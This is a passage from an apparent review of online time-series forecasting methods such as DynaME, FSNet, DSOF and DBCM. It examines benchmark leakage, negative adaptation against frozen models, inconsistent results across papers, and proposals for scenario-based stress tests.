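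DynaME could use a slow level of this kind, with the generalist as the default and the gate's mixture of experts as the other candidate. In the example of the unstable update, the generalist's loss would jump to 225, and weight would shift to the mixture. Nobody has tested this, and the theoretical guarantee would be weak. For data between −5 and 5, the same discounted bound is 13.9 per step, more than twice DynaME's average MSE on any dataset at any horizon. The feedback delay would weaken the guarantee further.

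Hong and colleagues give no regret bound for DynaME, and the danger signal can't provide one. If the combined forecast has a steady MSE of 22 while the generalist alone would have 5, the signal fades to zero, and the system's loss is 17 higher than the generalist's at every step. Only the gate can correct this, and there is no proven limit on how long it may take.

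## Stability and rapid adaptation in benchmark tests

Since DynaME has no regret bound, the case for it rests on tests. Researchers want such systems to be stable as well as accurate, but they use "stable" for three different properties:

- **No error spikes.** For Hong and colleagues, a stable system keeps its error low when the data suddenly change.
- **No forgetting.** Pham, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting*, take the word from research on continual learning, where a stable model keeps its knowledge of old patterns while it learns new ones.
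- **No negative adaptation.** Jeon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DBCM*, apply it to methods whose updates do not make forecasts worse than those of the frozen model.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A frozen model forgets nothing and can't undergo negative adaptation, but its error can more than triple after a sudden change, as it did during the French lockdown. A model that quickly discards old data may recover well from every spike and still have to relearn the weekend pattern every week. Most benchmark tables contain only an average MSE, which combines the effects of all three.

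### Information leakage in early tests

Pham and colleagues used a procedure that later studies copied. They trained each model on the first 25% of the data, then had it forecast and learn through the remaining 75%. In each round, the model received a lookback window, forecast the next H values and then learned from all H true values before the next round.

Training a model on the true values for each forecast before it makes the next one is realistic at a horizon of 1, because the outcome has arrived by then. At a horizon of 24, it leaks future information. With hourly data, the model forecasts at noon on Wednesday for the hours up to noon on Thursday, then trains on the true values for all of them before it makes its 1 p.m. forecast. It has then already seen 23 of the 24 values it is about to forecast. Models that fit their latest example faster gain more from this leakage.

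Pham and colleagues designed their method, FSNet, to learn quickly. It adds an adapter and a memory to every layer of a convolutional network. The adapter keeps a running average of the layer's recent gradients, which show how training is changing the layer's parameters, and converts this average into factors that rescale the layer's weights and outputs. The memory stores 32 sets of past factors. When a fast and a slow average of the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, which suggests that the pattern has changed, the layer retrieves the two most relevant sets and mixes them with its current factors.

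One of FSNet's results looks like a sign of leakage. On artificial data that switched abruptly between simple random processes, its MSE fell from 1.391 at a horizon of 1 to 1.299 at a horizon of 24, although distant values of such a process are harder to forecast than the next one. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because learning from 24 values per step instead of one can also speed up training.

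The table compares FSNet's original scores at a horizon of 24 with those from a leakage-free test by Li and colleagues.

| Dataset | Original test | Leakage-free test |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.687 | 3.079 |
| ETTm1 | 0.115 | 0.763 |
| Traffic | 0.362 | 0.458 |
| Electricity | 6.051 | 6.143 |

Without leakage, the error is roughly four to seven times as high on the two transformer datasets but hardly changes on the electricity dataset. The tests also differ in other ways, so these ratios are only a rough guide to how much leakage lowered the error.

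OneNet's reported error reduction of about 50% dates from the same period. Zhang and colleagues compared OneNet with FSNet in 12 settings, eight of which had horizons of 24 or 48, where leakage could occur. At a horizon of 1, OneNet reduced error by 18% on ETTh2 and 25% on electricity. In the leakage-free test, where both methods used the same type of convolutional backbone, OneNet had a higher MSE than FSNet in 11 of 15 settings.

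Leakage still occurs in recent work. Jeon and colleagues point out that COSA, a 2026 method that corrects the output of a frozen forecaster, learns from the outcomes of each batch of forecasts right after scoring it, even if some of those outcomes still lie in the future. When they applied COSA's procedure to their own method, its average MSE across datasets with iTransformer fell only from 0.344 to 0.336, but this average conceals a much larger drop on exchange rates at a horizon of 720, from 0.818 to 0.598.

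### Fast and slow learning without leakage

Without leakage, a model has to learn from old complete examples, from recent incomplete ones, or from both. DSOF and Act-Now use both.

According to *Learning with Calibration* (2025), DSOF's developers pointed out the leakage in earlier tests and scored only forecasts of values the model had not yet seen. DSOF has a slow stream that trains on complete examples and replays older ones, and a fast stream that adapts to recent data, using estimates in place of missing outcomes.

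*Act Now* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pair of buffers. The slow buffer supplies complete examples, which a separate processor can train on without interrupting the forecasts. The fast buffer supplies examples for which only some outcomes are known. At noon, for example, a 24-hour forecast issued at midnight has 12 known hourly outcomes. Act-Now fills in the other 12 hours with its newest forecast and trains the model to bring the midnight forecast closer to the combined series.

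This relies on the newer forecast being better than the older one. That is usually a reasonable assumption, but after a regime change both may contain the same error. If the town's factory has closed and the model still predicts the old demand, training on the filled-in hours reinforces that error.

Liang and colleagues report that many online methods stop working properly when leakage is removed. On data traffic from mobile base stations in a Chinese city, at a horizon of 24, FSNet had an MSE of 10.385 and a frozen model had 3.054. The frozen model used a network that Liang and colleagues designed, while FSNet has its own convolutional backbone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of updating. Two simpler methods that used the new network and replayed stored examples had MSEs of 2.979 and 2.958, slightly better than the frozen model, and Act-Now had 2.547.

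Their headline improvement of 28.4% on this dataset is misleading because it equals the sum of two separate reductions, 14.5% against one replay method and 13.9% against the other. The 19.5% they report for a dataset from Milan has the same problem.

There is less evidence that these designs prevent forgetting. The best candidate is a test of FSNet's memory on the artificial data at a horizon of 1, where no leakage can occur. Removing the memory raised the MSE from 1.391 to 1.734 when old patterns returned abruptly. In these data, each value is 0.1 to 0.6 times the previous one, plus noise. If the noise has the same variance throughout, always forecasting the mean would give an MSE of at most about 1.55, and probably between 1.2 and 1.45. So FSNet did about as well as a constant forecast when it had the memory, and worse when it didn't.

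The version without memory also has exactly the same MSE and mean absolute error on a second artificial dataset with gradual changes. Two datasets are unlikely to produce identical results, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.

### DynaME's main results

Hong and colleagues compared DynaME with plain fine-tuning, PROCEED, DSOF and SOLID, which fine-tunes a model on past examples that resemble the current input. They used five datasets, three backbones and horizons of 24, 48 and 96. They trained on the first 20% of each dataset, validated on the next 5% and ran the online test on the rest. The feedback delay applied to every method.

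DynaME had the lowest MSE in 44 of the 45 settings. The exception was iTransformer on traffic at a horizon of 24, where plain fine-tuning scored 0.392 and DynaME 0.395. Many of the leads are small. By calculation from the published table, DynaME's MSE is on average 4.8% below that of its best competitor, and 12 of its 44 leads are under 2%. On electricity with iTransformer, no lead exceeds 0.6%. The largest lead overall, 13%, is on traffic with xPatch.

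The average lead is 3.4% at a horizon of 24, 5.7% at 48 and 5.2% at 96. The danger signal barely responds at a horizon of 96, so most of the lead there probably comes from the specialists and the gate.

The comparison doesn't include a frozen model, so it can't show whether DynaME avoids negative adaptation. Plain fine-tuning can be worse than leaving the model unchanged, so beating it is not enough.

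### Updated models against frozen ones

Li and colleagues included frozen models in their leakage-free test of Unmix Drift. They used the same five datasets and three horizons, with PatchTST, iTransformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), and averaged the results of three runs. They did not test DynaME.

The benefit of updating varied widely. On electricity at a horizon of 24, fine-tuning cut the TCN's MSE from 57.8 to 6.3. On traffic, it improved PatchTST by only 0.5% to 1.6%. On ETTh2, it made the TCN 2% to 6% worse at every horizon.

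On the electricity data, the MSE fell by 89%, but the mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses, fell by only 39%. Most of the gain in MSE must therefore come from reducing a limited number of very large errors. A frozen PatchTST scored 4.2 on the same data, better than the TCN with any of the updating methods, so choosing a better backbone improved accuracy more than updating a poor one.

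A count from the published table shows how often each method had a higher MSE than the frozen version of the same backbone. SOLID++ is a version of SOLID that keeps fine-tuning throughout the stream.

| Method | Settings tested | Worse than the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Unmix Drift | 45 | 0 |
| PROCEED | 45 | 1 |
| SOLID++ | 45 | 2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 45 | 3 |
| FSNet (TCN only) | 15 | 2 |
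| OneNet | 45 | 11 |
| DSOF | 45 | 27 |

Negative adaptation is therefore rare for careful methods on these benchmarks, and even plain fine-tuning usually helps. The exception is DSOF, which generally improved the initially poor TCN but made the two Transformers worse in 25 of 30 settings. This may be because a good frozen model leaves less room for improvement, while aggressive updates still add noise.

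### The same method in two papers

Results for DSOF also differ widely between papers. With PatchTST on ETTh2 at a horizon of 24, it scored 1.850 in the test by Hong and colleagues and 9.761 in the one by Li and colleagues. This gap is far larger than any improvement either group reports over the best competing method.

Different data splits are an unlikely explanation, because many of the two papers' scores agree closely. In the same setting, plain fine-tuning scored 2.062 in one paper and 2.092 in the other. With iTransformer, DSOF's scores agree to within about 3% on four of the five datasets at every horizon.

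Tuning is a more plausible explanation. Li and colleagues chose the online learning rate for each dataset and backbone on the validation stream. If they used the same 5% for validation, that stream covers only about 36 days of ETTh2, and a rate that works well over a calm month can cause unstable updates later. A difference in how the two groups connected DSOF to PatchTST could also cause instability.

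There may also be errors in the table. As the horizon grows from 24 to 96, DSOF's MSE in this setting rises from 9.761 to 10.840 and then falls to 6.150, while its mean absolute error keeps rising, from 1.115 to 1.206 and 1.604, which is possible but odd. In the TCN results on traffic, DSOF and PROCEED have exactly the same MSE at all three horizons (0.420, 0.460 and 0.574). Unmix Drift's largest lead over PROCEED, 12%, depends on the last of these figures.

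The quality of the simplest models also affects the comparison. On the weather data, the frozen PatchTST in Li and colleagues' test scored 0.746, 1.006 and 1.311 at the three horizons. DynaME with PatchTST scored 11% to 14% higher in its own paper, at 0.845, 1.146 and 1.456. On traffic at a horizon of 24, fine-tuned PatchTST scored 0.511 in Hong and colleagues' test but 0.376 in Li and colleagues', the same as DynaME. DynaME might still improve a better-trained PatchTST. But a method's lead over a rival in one paper can disappear against the same rival's score in another, so comparing scores across papers can't establish whether DynaME or Unmix Drift is better.

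### DynaME against a frozen model

Jeon and colleagues compared DynaME with a frozen iTransformer and their own method, DBCM. DBCM keeps the forecaster frozen and adds two small trainable modules, one to correct the input window and one to correct the forecast. Each module combines a correction shared by all the series with a smaller one for each series. The test used six datasets and horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720. The table gives the MSE averaged over the four horizons.

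| Dataset | Frozen | DynaME | DBCM | Horizons at which DynaME was worse than frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.540 | 0.546 | 0.516 | 3 |
| ETTh2 | 0.328 | 0.324 | 0.314 | 1 |
| ETTm1 | 0.472 | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0 |
| ETTm2 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.219 | 2 |
| Exchange rates | 0.391 | 0.397 | 0.341 | 3 |
| Weather | 0.258 | 0.245 | 0.242 | 0 |
| **All** | 0.3687 | 0.3614 | 0.3444 | 9 of 24 |

DynaME improved on the frozen model by only 2% overall, while DBCM improved on it in every setting and by 6.6% overall. Where DynaME did worse than the frozen model, its error was usually less than 2% higher, but on exchange rates it was up to 8% higher. Exchange rates have no dependable daily or weekly cycle, so the specialists have few recurring patterns to use.

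On ETTm1, by contrast, DynaME had the lowest error at three of the four horizons. At a horizon of 96, its MSE was 13% lower than the frozen model's.

This is the most direct evidence of negative adaptation in DynaME, but it shows little about the fallback. The average MSE was below 1 in every setting. For the danger signal to reach 0.5, a regime change has to raise the MSE by about 42 at a horizon of 96 and by about 315 at a horizon of 720. The signal probably stayed close to zero almost all the time, so the generalist had little more than its minimum extra weight.

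At the longest horizon, 720 steps, a single training pair for a specialist covers 96 + 720 = 816 steps, but the longest history buffer in Hong and colleagues' experiments held 672. DynaME would need a longer buffer to fit any specialist at that horizon, and its best settings might be quite different from the published ones.

The test conditions were also more favourable to the frozen model. The model trained on the first 60% or 70% of each dataset, and the test covered only the last 20%. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on 20% and then forecast a stream almost four times as long. Pham and colleagues observed that most of the sharp error peaks in their benchmarks came in the first 40% of the data and that the rest was fairly stationary, so a test on the last 20% probably contains less drift.

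DBCM had a further advantage because it can revise its forecasts. It collects several successive forecasts, learns from the outcomes that have arrived, and replaces the parts that still lie in the future. Jeon and colleagues score these revised forecasts, which is not leakage because the method never trains on unknown values. But a grid operator who must commit to a schedule at noon cannot use a revision from the following morning. A fairer comparison would score both methods on the forecasts they issued at noon.

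Keeping the forecaster frozen does not guarantee good results. DynaTTA, another method of this kind, uses an estimate of the current drift to adjust how fast its correction module learns. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, it did worse than the frozen model alone in 67 of 72 settings. With iTransformer, its average MSE was 0.498, compared with 0.369 for the frozen model. On the weather data at a horizon of 336, it more than doubled the error, from 0.280 to 0.648.

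DynaTTA has 15 settings to tune, and Jeon and colleagues took the values they used from another paper. They also report trouble reproducing results with the official software. These losses may come from poor settings or faulty code rather than from the idea behind DynaTTA. Even so, they suggest that in any system that changes its behaviour in response to estimated drift, including DynaME, the rule for adapting can harm forecasts more than the drift does.

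### Tests with injected changes

Ordinary benchmarks don't record when a regime change occurred or how large it was. TTFBench addresses this by adding artificial changes to the test data while leaving the training and validation data unchanged. The changes include trends, new cycles, abrupt regime changes and noise of varying strength.

Jeon and colleagues used the harder benchmark to test DBCM with three forecasters. With DLinear, DBCM cut the average MSE from 0.407 to 0.383, or 6.0%, compared with 7.3% on the original test data. With FreTS, which works on the frequencies in the data, it cut the error by 5.4% on the harder benchmark and 6.8% on the original data. Adaptation thus helped slightly less on the harder data, although they chose the benchmark partly because mild drift might understate the value of adaptation.

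With iTransformer, DBCM did better than a competing method, TAFAS, in most settings but had a slightly higher average MSE, 0.395 against 0.390. This was largely due to the exchange-rate forecasts at a horizon of 720, where DBCM had an MSE of 1.121 and TAFAS 0.905.

The changes seem to have been mild on some datasets. The frozen iTransformer's MSE on ETTm1 at a horizon of 96 was 0.376 both with and without them, while on the weather data it rose from 0.172 to 0.226. The results average over all types of change and come from one random version of the benchmark, so they can't show how well any method recovers from a regime change in particular. DynaME was not part of this test, but its danger signal would probably have stayed inactive at these long horizons anyway.

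### What an average error hides

Three forecasters can have the same average MSE over 1,000 steps and behave very differently:

| Forecaster | Error over 1,000 steps | Highest MSE | Steps with MSE above 5 | Average MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 for 20 steps, otherwise 1 | 101 | 20 | 3 |
| B | 11 for 200 steps, otherwise 1 | 11 | 200 | 3 |
| C | Always 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Forecaster A would be dangerous for a power grid that can't tolerate even one very large error. Forecaster B recovers slowly, which could exhaust reserves that last only a few days. Forecaster C is never very accurate but never fails badly.

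Average MSE doesn't show whether a method adapted rapidly to one large change or forecast slightly better in normal times. With PatchTST on ETTh2 at a horizon of 24, DynaME's average MSE is 0.035 lower than PROCEED's, which adds up to 455 over about 13,000 steps. That total could come from a single day (24 steps) on which DynaME's MSE was 19 lower, or from an advantage of 0.035 at every step.

False alarms barely change the average error. If a faulty meter reading moves weight to the generalist for 45 steps and raises the MSE by 0.3 during that time, the average over 13,000 steps rises by only 0.001. For DynaME, such an alarm may be almost harmless. But in a system like PILOT, where an alarm starts retraining, a false alarm uses computing time and can make later forecasts worse.

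### Proposals for stress tests

*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, October 2026) argues that researchers should test forecasters on specific, realistic failures. Most current robustness tests add random noise, delete random values or make small changes designed to mislead the model, but real failures have more structure. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, for example, record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor outages occurred together, and each affected what came next.

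Zhao and colleagues propose publishing every test case with a description of the scenario, the rule that produced the change, the rule's parameters and a difficulty level. For the town's factory, the scenario could be a closure, the rule a permanent drop in demand, and the parameters the drop's size and date. Testers could then increase the drop in steps to find the size at which a forecaster fails.

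They sort failures by whether the change is temporary or lasting and whether it affects one variable or several. They also recommend varying process changes and measurement faults separately. This matters for DynaME because a faulty reading and the first hour of a regime change can produce the same danger signal. They suggest replacing a single average with measures such as recovery time, error at the peak and time spent beyond a safe limit.

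One objection to artificial scenarios is that they are less realistic than historical ones. Zhao and colleagues reply that severe failures are too rare to provide enough test cases, and that a scenario is realistic if it preserves the structure of real events. Their reply is reasonable when engineers understand the cause, as with a factory closure, but less convincing for something like a pandemic, because few people designing a test in 2019 would have made every weekday resemble a Saturday.

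Developers might also tune their systems to the published scenarios. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues suggest withholding some combinations of parameters. For DynaME, some sequences of events would also have to be withheld, because its behaviour depends on earlier events. A forecaster that handles a closure well in a calm year may fail if the closure comes two days after a false alarm.

Their proposal defines each test case as one input window and its outcomes, but testing an online forecaster requires a continuous stream because the forecaster has to detect a change, learn from it and recover. A suitable test for DynaME could modify a real stream in separate runs, adding a lasting jump in demand, one faulty reading, a change from eight-hour to twelve-hour factory shifts, or a return to an earlier pattern. The test would need to include several sizes of each change and compare each run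 with one on the unaltered stream.

Such a test could measure all three kinds of stability. The highest error after the jump would show how well the system limits spikes. Comparing its error when a pattern first appears with its error when the pattern returns would show how much it has forgotten. Comparing the model with a frozen copy running alongside it would reveal negative adaptation. The test should also record the generalist's error, the danger signal and the weights at every step. Recovery times should be based on when the system issues its first accurate forecast, because a 24-hour forecast can't be fully scored until a day later.
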